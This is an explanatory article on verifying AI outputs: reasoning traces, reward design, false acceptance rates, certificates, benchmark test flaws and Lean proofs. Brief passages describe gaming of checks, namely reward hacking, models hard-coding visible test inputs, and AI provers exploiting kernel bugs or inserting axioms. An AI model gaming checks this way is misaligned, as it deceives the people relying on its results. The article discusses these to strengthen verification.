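# Checking whether an AI system's output is correct, and why its reasoning trace is not enough

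## What it means for an AI output to be correct, and what a check can show

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Many recent ones are reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text that works towards an answer before giving it. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People who receive an answer want to know whether it is right, and often could not have worked it out themselves. They can check it in ways that range from substituting the answer back into the problem to bringing in an outside auditor. Reading the trace is the most readily available check, so it matters how much a trace can establish.

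An extreme example of the difficulty began on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory "exists", meaning that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a firm mathematical footing. This is the first part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists to assess the result, and that on 10 November they said they were satisfied, though "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written argument.

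Five experts vouched for a result without fully following its written argument. They had some reason to, because the model had also produced about a million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. The physicists focused on comparing the statement that code proves with the statement the problem requires.

An *output* is whatever a system delivers for use, such as an answer, a program, a proof, a report or an action. A *specification* states what an output must satisfy to count as correct. A *check* is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as verifying a proof in Lean, having a physicist work through it by hand, or having a second language model grade it. The 1,147 pages are an output because OpenAI handed them over for use, and the trace is whatever the model wrote while producing them.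 Outsiders may never see the trace. Smithsonian Magazine reported that when OpenAI publicised an earlier AI solution to an 80-year-old mathematical problem, it published a "rewritten summary" of the model's chain of thought and withheld the original.

### Verification and validation

Correctness is relative to a specification, so checking has two parts. *Verification* is checking whether the output meets the specification, and *validation* is checking whether the specification is the right one.

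Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of names, and tests it by checking that the names in the result are in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list contains no two names out of order. The test worked as intended, but the user forgot to specify that the result must contain the same names as the input. Further testing against the same specification would not reveal this omission.

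The Yang–Mills committee faced the same problem on a larger scale. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that the hard question was whether the theorem proved is the one announced. They contrasted this with the validity of the formal proof, "which a computer settles". In a statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues describe their work as validation, in which they compared the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with those standard in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had at first offered as the test of its claim was a little too weak to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory, so even a flawless machine verification of it would have established less than OpenAI had announced. The committee had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission then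 passed.

The specification is still disputed. The official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, expressly excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the OpenAI proof is of exactly this kind. The dispute continues even though Jaffe sits on the committee. Woit objects that the theorem falls short of what the prize problem requires, not that the proof contains a false step. Lean cannot check whether the theorem meets those requirements.

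Verifying a single output is also different from measuring a system. A developer may report that a model answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) objects that such aggregate scores obscure what happens in individual cases. A user with one answer can't tell from the score whether that answer is correct. The score is still a useful starting estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, provided that the user's question resembles the test questions and the test was large enough to keep sampling error small.

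### How reasoning traces come about

What a reader can learn from a trace depends partly on what the developers rewarded in training. A base model first learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one such recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a first model, R1-Zero, it sampled 16 outputs for each question, using a template that instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Fixed rules assigned two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on the final result. For mathematics, a program compared the answer with the known one, and for code, it ran the submission on test cases. The format reward went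 to outputs that put their reasoning inside the tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, and the traces grew steadily longer although neither reward depended on length.

The procedure gives each output an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16 outputs, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs for a question end in the right answer and score 1, the others score 0, and all 16 keep to the format, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If one of the four right outputs reached its answer through two errors that cancelled out, it still gets +1.7, and training raises the probability of its whole text, including the errors.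 An output with three pages of sound reasoning and a mistake in the last line gets −0.6 for all three pages.

For the finished R1, DeepSeek added rewards that depend on the trace. One rewarded the share of the trace's words in the target language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. Another used a model to score the whole response, including the trace, for harmlessness. The helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary. DeepSeek also trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. These changes probably make a trace more pleasant to read, but none of the rewards tests whether each step follows from the one before.

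*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) again describes simple rules and test cases as sufficient for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, a model scores the attempts against a rubric. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, describes using only prompts whose answers a program can check. According to the report, this avoided the need for a learned scorer whose noise could dominate the training signal. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) does include a reward for reasoning, but sets it to zero when the final answer is wrong, however logical the steps appear.

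The clearest exception comes from theorem proving, where there is often no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write proofs and another to score each proof 1, 0.5 or 0 for completeness and rigour. They changed the reward because a model can reach a correct answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors". Even here, the score is for the proof the model delivers, which is itself an output.

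On many problems, rewarding right answers indirectly rewards sound steps, because sound steps are the most dependable way to reach those answers. Rewarding answers therefore does not necessarily produce bad traces. The strength of this effect seems to depend on the task. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that such training made a small model depend less on its own trace in 19 of 40 tasks.

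### A right answer, a valid trace and a faithful trace

A model can give a correct answer even when its reasoning trace is invalid. A trace is *valid* if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and it ends in the answer. Suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64, and its trace strikes out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator, leaving 1/4. The answer is correct, but the trace is invalid because striking out digits is not a rule of arithmetic. The same method turns 15/45 into 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/3.

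Suppose instead that the model writes, "Divide 16 and 64 by 16, which gives 1/4." This trace is valid. But if 16/64 = 1/4 occurred so often in the training data that the model would have answered 1/4 whatever reasoning it wrote first, the trace is not *faithful*, because it does not describe what led the model to its answer. The trace with the struck-out digits, however, may be faithful, if the model did arrive at 1/4 by striking out digits.

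Nwadike and colleagues draw the same distinction and suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Checking validity requires only a person or program that can judge each step by the rules of the subject, with no experiment on the model. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks of validity wherever possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic, and regard a judge's scores against a rubric as weaker evidence.

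If every step of a trace follows and the trace ends in the answer, the answer is right, provided the problem as stated is the specification the user cares about. A fully valid trace is in effect a proof. But a right answer does not imply a valid trace, as the struck-out sixes show. A faithful trace does not establish whether the answer is right, since an accurate report of a bad method may end in a right answer or a wrong one.

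A user who can test the answer directly, here by multiplying 1/4 by 64 and getting 16, needs neither a valid trace nor a faithful one. A user who can confirm every step of the trace does not need to know that it is faithful. Confirming 999 steps out of 1,000 may give good evidence, but it is not a proof. Faithfulness matters for predicting what the same system will do with the next problem. A user who knew that the model strikes out digits would not trust it with 15/45, where striking out the 5s gives 1/4 instead of 1/3.

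### How much an acceptance is worth

Most checks cannot prove that an output is correct, and they can make two kinds of error. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Even a program that only compares a final answer with a known one can make both errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such program that lost the exponent when reading *a*², so it could confuse *a*² with *a*, and another that may misjudge answers in an unusual format.

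Neither rate is quite what the user is after. The user has an output that passed, and wants the probability that it is correct. This also depends on how many of the outputs were correct before anyone checked them. Call that share *c*, the false acceptance rate *a* and the false rejection rate *r*. Of all outputs, a fraction *c*(1 − *r*) are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − *c*)*a* are wrong and pass. The probability that an accepted output is correct is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

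P(correct | accepted) = *c*(1 − *r*) / [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

A check that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones has *r* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.20. If 700 of 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts 665 of the correct ones and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so an accepted output is correct with probability 665/725, or about 92%. On harder problems, where only 200 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the same check accepts 190 correct outputs and 160 of the 800 wrong ones. The probability then drops to 190/350, or about 54%, even though *r* and *a* are unchanged.

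Reducing false acceptances fixes this. With *a* at 2%, only 16 wrong outputs pass, and the figure returns to 190/206, about 92%. Reducing false rejections hardly helps, since a check that accepted all 200 correct outputs but still passed 160 wrong ones would reach only 56%. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − *r*)/*a*, which is 4.75 for the original check and 47.5 for the stricter one. Eliminating false rejections raises the numerator only from 0.95 to 1, while reducing false acceptances can shrink the denominator by a much larger factor.

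In practice, users rarely know *c*, which weakens the calculation. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, produced largely by an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that the company soon retracted three of them and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. The errors found so far don't set an upper limit on how many remain.

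The false acceptance rate *a* can also change with the problems. Shao and colleagues remark that errors in proofs become subtler as the problems get harder, so a check may be most likely to miss errors in the outputs that most need checking. If the harder problems in the example doubled *a* to 40%, the probability that an accepted output is correct would fall from 54% to 37%. Training can also raise *a*. A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to produce outputs that the check wrongly accepts, a failure known as reward hacking, and a false acceptance rate measured before training then no longer applies. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using learned scorers to train R1-Zero.

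## Checking the answer directly by calculation, certificates and tests

A user can sometimes confirm an answer without knowing anything about how the system reached it. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 among the numbers he believed to be prime. He was wrong, and in 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave two factors:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2⁶⁷ − 1

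Anyone can confirm this with one long multiplication, which takes 108 single-digit products by hand. Finding the factors is much harder. Every factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 134, so someone who knew this could try just 135, 269, 403 and so on, but would still need 1,445,580 attempts to reach the smaller factor. The product is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

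The multiplication shows only that these two numbers are factors. A user who had asked for prime factors would still have to check that both are prime, which they are. If a system had answered, as Mersenne did, that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, there would be nothing to multiply. That answer claims that no smaller factors exist, so it needs other evidence than the testable example that usually comes with a claim of existence. For some problems, the evidence that something doesn't exist is enormous.

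### A random check with a known error rate

Suppose a system claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheaper check:

1. Make a list *v* of n entries, choosing 0 or 1 for each by a coin toss.
2. Multiply B by *v*, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(B*v*).
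3. Multiply C by *v*.
4. Reject C if A(B*v*) and C*v* differ anywhere, and otherwise accept it.

If C is right, the two results always agree, because A(B*v*) = (AB)*v*. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of D*v* is then *d* times the *j*th coin toss, plus terms that do not depend on that toss. If all the other tosses are held fixed, changing the *j*th from 0 to 1 changes the entry by *d*, so at most one of the two values makes it zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

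A small example illustrates the bound. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 in place of 50. With *v* = (1, 0), A(B*v*) and C*v* are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With *v* = (0, 1), A(B*v*) is (22, 50) and C*v* is (22, 51), so the check rejects the product. The check detects the error with two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), and misses it with (0, 0) and (1, 0).

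Twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses reduce the chance of missing an error to at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, at n² operations each time. For n = 1,000, all twenty rounds take 60 million operations, compared with 1 billion for recomputing the product. For n = 10,000, they take 6 billion, compared with 1 trillion. Faster ways of multiplying matrices narrow the gap, but the check still takes fewer operations for large n.

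In the formula for accepted outputs, this check has a false rejection rate of zero and a false acceptance rate below one in a million. Even if only one in 1,000 of this system's products were right, a product that passed would have about a 99.9% probability of being right. The bound on false acceptance holds for every wrong product, including one designed to get past the check, as long as the designer could not predict the coin tosses. Harder problems and training a model against the check do not weaken the bound. Few of the checks people use on AI outputs have a guarantee like this.

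Checking some results in linear algebra requires a longer exchange. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes one in which a verifier sends a series of challenges to the party that computed the result, then accepts or rejects the result based on the replies.

### Certificates and a 200-terabyte proof

A *certificate* is extra data delivered with an answer that lets a simple, trusted program, the checker, confirm the answer. A *certifying algorithm* produces a certificate every time it runs. Its users don't need a guarantee that the algorithm is free of bugs, because an algorithm that gives a wrong answer should also fail to produce a certificate that the checker accepts. They only have to trust the checker, which can be far shorter than the algorithm.

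The most thorough use of this idea is in SAT solvers, programs that look for values that satisfy a formula made of true-or-false variables. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used them to study whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5) is all one colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize for this question. They found that it is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

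The formula has one variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two conditions, called clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. A single valid colouring is enough to show that 7,824 is possible, and a computer can check it in a second. Showing that 7,825 is impossible means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, which are too many to check one by one, so the solver has to produce a proof.

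Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, illustrate such proofs with a formula small enough to follow by hand. It has three variables, here called *p*, *q* and *s*, and five clauses:

- *p* or *q*
- not *p*, or *q*
- *p*, or not *q*
- not *p*, or *s*
- not *q*, or not *s*

The proof first adds the clause "*p*". To check this step, the program assumes that *p* is false. The first clause then forces *q* to be true, which makes the third clause false, so *p* must be true. The proof next adds "*q*", which the second clause now forces, and "*s*", which the fourth clause forces. With *q* and *s* both true, the last clause is false, so no values satisfy the formula. The program checks each step by searching mechanically for a contradiction, which takes no mathematical insight.

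The Pythagorean proof contains many such steps, along with a few that are safe even though they do not follow from the formula. For example, Heule and colleagues fixed the colour of the number 2,520. No clause requires this, but swapping red and blue throughout any solution gives another solution, so if any solution existed, there would be one with the chosen colour. They then split the problem into a million cases, had a solver refute each one, and produced a further proof that the cases cover every possibility. A human reader could easily overlook a missing case in a list that long.

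The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Finding it took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking it took about 16,000. The check is simple but slow, and it saves much less work than multiplying Cole's factors does. Heule and colleagues published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 more hours of processor time.

Nobody has read this proof or ever will. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". It still establishes the theorem, because a program has checked all of it by fixed rules. A person can follow a small part of the explanation. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², the number 7,825 can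 take neither colour. A reader can confirm both equations with a calculator, but must rely on the machine-checked proof for the claim about every valid colouring, which makes up nearly all of the argument.

Such a check can be trusted only if the checker is correct, and the standard checker at the time was a complicated program that nobody had proved correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues designed a proof format that lists the clauses needed for each step in the order of use, so the checker no longer has to search for them. A working checker for this format fits into 25 lines of Python. A faster version in C verified 280 proofs from solver competitions in about 14 minutes, where the standard checker needed more than a day. The 14 minutes don't include converting the proofs to the new format, which they did with a modified version of the standard checker. They then wrote a version in Coq, a proof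 assistant, proved that it accepts only valid proofs, and used it to verify the 200-terabyte proof again.

Even then, people have to check the specification. The checker confirms that a formula has no solution, but someone has to confirm that the formula expresses the question about Pythagorean triples. Heule and colleagues generated the formula with 19 lines of C, short enough to inspect by eye. The Yang–Mills committee did the same kind of checking on definitions that were much harder to compare.

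### Models trained to prove their answers

A SAT solver produces a proof as a by-product of its search; a language model doesn't, but developers can train one to produce a certificate. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model a *self-proving model*. After giving an answer, the model must prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a short program, written by hand for the task, that may query the model over several rounds.

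The verifier must have two properties. *Completeness* means that some honest prover can always get the verifier to accept the right answer. *Soundness* means that no prover, even one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code, can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer to any question with probability above a small number *s*. If the verifier accepts a model's answers to some kind of question with probability β, the model therefore answers those questions correctly with probability at least β − *s*.

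β is an average, like a benchmark score, and it may drop on unfamiliar questions. The bound *s* caps the false acceptance rate on each individual question, whatever happens to the model, so a model that gets worse will mostly fail to get answers accepted.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. They trained a small language model (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers known as Bézout coefficients. For 84 and 36 the right answer is 12, and the coefficients 1 and −2 prove it. 12 divides both numbers, and since 1 × 84 − 2 × 36 = 12, any common divisor of 84 and 36 must also divide 12, so none is larger. No coefficients could prove an answer of 6, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 36 is a multiple of 12. The same is true of any wrong answer, so *s* is exactly zero in this case.

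They compared several ways of training. One had the model imitate proofs that the verifier accepts. Another continued from there with reinforcement learning, in which only accepted proofs counted. A third also showed the model some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor and the coefficients. They tested on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
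|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none given |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training the model to produce proofs lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. No wrong answer could pass the verifier, but the verifier also rejects right answers whose proofs are wrong. It rejected about 39% of right answers after training by plain imitation, and just under 3% after training with intermediate steps.

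The intermediate steps are a kind of reasoning trace. They helped the model find a proof much more often, but the verifier did not use them as evidence that the answer was correct. A simple program removed them before the proof reached the verifier, which checked only the answer and the two coefficients.

The experiment has little practical use, since Euclid's algorithm computes these divisors quickly and without error. Amit and colleagues also name as a limitation that each task needed its own model and verifier. In theory, the approach works for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But writing a verifier requires a formal definition of the right answer, and no such definition exists for a good business plan. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the guarantee in the classical theory also assumes the verifier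 is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, while a person who reviews an answer may make mistakes. A person who questions a chatbot at length is acting much like the verifier, but without the bound on *s*.

### Proof that a model ran

A company that sells access to a model can, in principle, attach another kind of certificate to an output: a cryptographic proof that a specific model, with specific weights (the numbers that training sets), produced that output from a given input. This would show customers that the company had not secretly substituted a cheaper model and that nobody had altered the answer on the way, but it would not show that the answer was correct.

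A proof of execution would not show that the answer is right. It establishes that *y* = *f*(*x*), meaning that the delivered answer *y* is what the model computed for the question *x*. In lecture slides from MIT on self-proving models, the claim at issue is instead that *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*), where *f*\*(*x*) is the true answer. For example, a company could prove that a model that simplifies fractions by striking out digits ran as advertised, but the model's answer of 1/4 for 15/45 would still be wrong, because 15/45 is 1/3. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) likewise notes that some work inspired by proof systems aims to prove properties other than correctness.

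Such a proof can still help indirectly. If someone has measured a model's accuracy at 90% on similar questions, proof that this model produced the answer lets the user take 90% as a starting estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Without that proof, the user may be relying on a different model's test results.

### Tests in place of a specification

Programs rarely come with a certificate. Programmers usually have a set of tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The full specification covers every input the program may receive and is often not written down, so in practice programmers use the tests in its place.

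The best-studied example is SWE-bench, a benchmark built from the history of open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a bug report or feature request and the project's code as it stood at the time. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. A program then runs tests the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed until the developers made their own fix, and the patch should make them pass. The others already passed and should still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published 500 that passed the screening as SWE-bench Verified.

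Less than two years later, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not include. Another 5.1% had other faults.

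One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human developers happened to choose and that isn't in the task description. A patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another task, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

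OpenAI chose the tasks most likely to have flaws, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly specify. The model's reasoning trace shows it recalling that the project had added such a parameter at about that time. It passed because it knew the project's history, which a programmer working only from the description would not have known.

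OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspect. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

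This audit also found tests weak enough to pass an incomplete fix. The engineers gave this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. On the engineers' count, it is at least 14.4%. Some of those passes may be correct patches that happened to satisfy over-strict tests, but a pass on a broken task is still poor evidence that a patch is correct.

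### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Over-strict tests are a nuisance to developers who want to compare models, but weak tests are a greater risk to someone about to install a patch, because accepting a wrong patch puts a bug into working software. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared each patch that had passed with the human developers' own fix. A tool called PatchDiff generated new tests meant to reveal differences in behaviour between the two, and found a difference for 29.6% of the patches on average. Not every difference is a mistake, since bug reports often leave some behaviour unspecified, so people then had to judge the suspicious patches one by one.

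Another way to find out is to ask the people who maintain the software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches, which gives some idea of how much reviewers differ. METR therefore counted 68% as full marks, so an approval rate of 34% would score 50%.

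Even with this allowance, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below those of the automated tests. The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the result does not show that half of the patches did not work. Both kinds of fault matter to a project, but the tests measure only behaviour.

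METR cautions against generalizing too far from this result. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and a chance to revise. The maintainers could not run the usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But the gap appeared in all three projects, so one strict reviewer is unlikely to explain it.

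### Making tests harder to pass by mistake

The easiest improvement is to run more of the tests that already exist. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed along with their fix. A patch may therefore pass even if it breaks something elsewhere in the project that an existing test would catch.

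Hiding the tests also helps. A model that can see three tests can write a program that recognises the three inputs and returns the expected results, and rewarding the model for passing encourages this. Hidden tests prevent it, provided that they test only what the task asks for. If they test for a requirement the task doesn't state, as in the `get_annotation` example, hiding them makes matters worse because the model has no fair way to learn of the requirement.

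Programmers can also have a computer generate inputs. For the program that sorts names, they would generate thousands of random lists and check after each run that the names are in order and that none has been lost or added. They don't need to work out the expected results in advance, only to know a property that every correct result must have. The chance of finding a bug depends on how many inputs it affects. If a bug affects 1% of the generated inputs, a test of 300 inputs will miss it about 5% of the time. If it affects one input in a million, even 1,000 inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Freivalds' check is mathematically guaranteed to expose any error on at least half of all coin tosses, but there is no such guarantee about the share of inputs that will reveal a bug in a program. An attacker may also search for an input that random testing would take years to reach.

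If there is a second program for the same job, users can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs, as with PatchDiff. The second program can be slow and simple, since it only has to be correct. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the specification left the case open. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if both programs share a misunderstanding, which is quite likely if the same model wrote them. Most users ask for a program because they don't already have one, so they have nothing to compare it with.

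Stronger tests can still reject correct code and accept wrong code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 90 patches for Django, a widely used Python framework for websites. All of them had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but a strengthened set of tests had rejected 60 and accepted 30. AI agents reviewed the patches using written rules, and the researchers checked the results. Eight of the 60 rejected patches turned out to be correct. In seven cases the new test required a detail such as the wording of a message, and in the eighth the test itself was broken. Three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong because each failed on an input that the official fix handles but no test used. In this sample, 10% of the patches that passed both sets of tests were therefore wrong. That figure is rough because the sample is small and comes from one project.

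### Outputs without a direct check

Much of what people ask AI systems for, such as summaries, forecasts and advice, can't be tested by running a program. OpenAI has experts write the tasks for GDPval, another of its benchmarks, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, an approach it calls resource-intensive. Even outputs that no program can test usually contain parts that a user can check directly, and those parts are worth separating from the rest.

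To check a summary, a program can search the original for every quotation, and a reader can compare the figures, names and dates. These checks catch invented material, which is a common and serious fault, but they don't catch omissions. For example, a summary of a medical trial would pass if it correctly reported that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60% of patients but left out that a placebo did so in 55%.

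A user can check a forecast directly against the outcome, but only after the event, and a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. If a system gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Before the event, a user can check that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%, that the data behind the forecast exist and are up to date, and that the question is precise enough to settle later. A forecast can pass all these checks and still rest on a poor model of the weather.

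Advice mixes the two and adds the user's own aims. Suppose a system advises a homeowner to switch to a new mortgage that costs $3,000 in fees and saves $100 a month. The homeowner can check the fees and interest rate with the bank, recalculate the monthly saving, and divide the fees by it to find that the switch pays for itself after 30 months. But the homeowner also has to predict whether they will still own the house by then, and whether the saving is worth the trouble depends on their preferences. The arithmetic therefore can't show that the advice is good, though it can show that the advice is bad, for instance if the saving turns out to be $10 a month and the fees would take 25 years to recover.

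## Checking AI-written proofs with a proof assistant

A mathematical proof is one of the few long outputs that a program can check from beginning to end. Someone must first write it in a formal language that spells out every step, which used to take experts months or years. Language models can now do much of this work, sometimes within a day. Many AI-written proofs therefore come as both a prose paper and a *formalisation*, a translation into the language of a proof assistant, usually Lean.

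Lean does not check whether a formal theorem means what people take it to mean (*statement fidelity*) or whether its formal proof follows the same argument as the prose (*proof fidelity*). So when a laboratory announces that Lean has verified its proof, the formal theorem may still differ from the claim in the announcement, and the formal proof may differ from the argument in the paper.

### How Lean works

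Take the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. One way to state and prove it in Lean is:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  have h2 : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) h2
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement. It introduces a real number *x*, assumes that *x* is at least −1, and gives the inequality to prove. The rest is the proof. It factorises the expression, shows that *x* + 1 is not negative, and uses the fact that a square times a non-negative number is not negative.

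The word `ring` calls a *tactic*, a small program that looks for a proof of one step, in this case by expanding brackets. Lean does not depend on tactics being correct, because each tactic has to produce a fully detailed proof in Lean's basic logic, and a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks every step. A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, and the kernel is its checker. If someone changed the factorisation above to (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², the proof would fail, because at *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the false factorisation is −1.

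Lean users often want to leave a step for later, so they write `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a proof of anything. If `sorry` replaced the last four lines above, the file would still compile, with only a warning. Users can also declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
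- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, as with 1/2 and 2/4.

Any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones is suspect, because a proof could declare the hard part of the theorem as an axiom and Lean would accept it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and shows whether the proof uses `sorry`. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, accepts a solution only if it contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms.

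The kernel can have bugs too. Developers have found and fixed bugs in the kernels of Lean and other proof assistants that would have let someone prove a false statement. An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug by chance, but an AI system that makes a huge number of attempts and stops at the first one Lean accepts may hit on a bug that no human author would have come across. The usual protection is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in both. Because a Lean proof is a file, anyone can also recheck it after a bug has been fixed.

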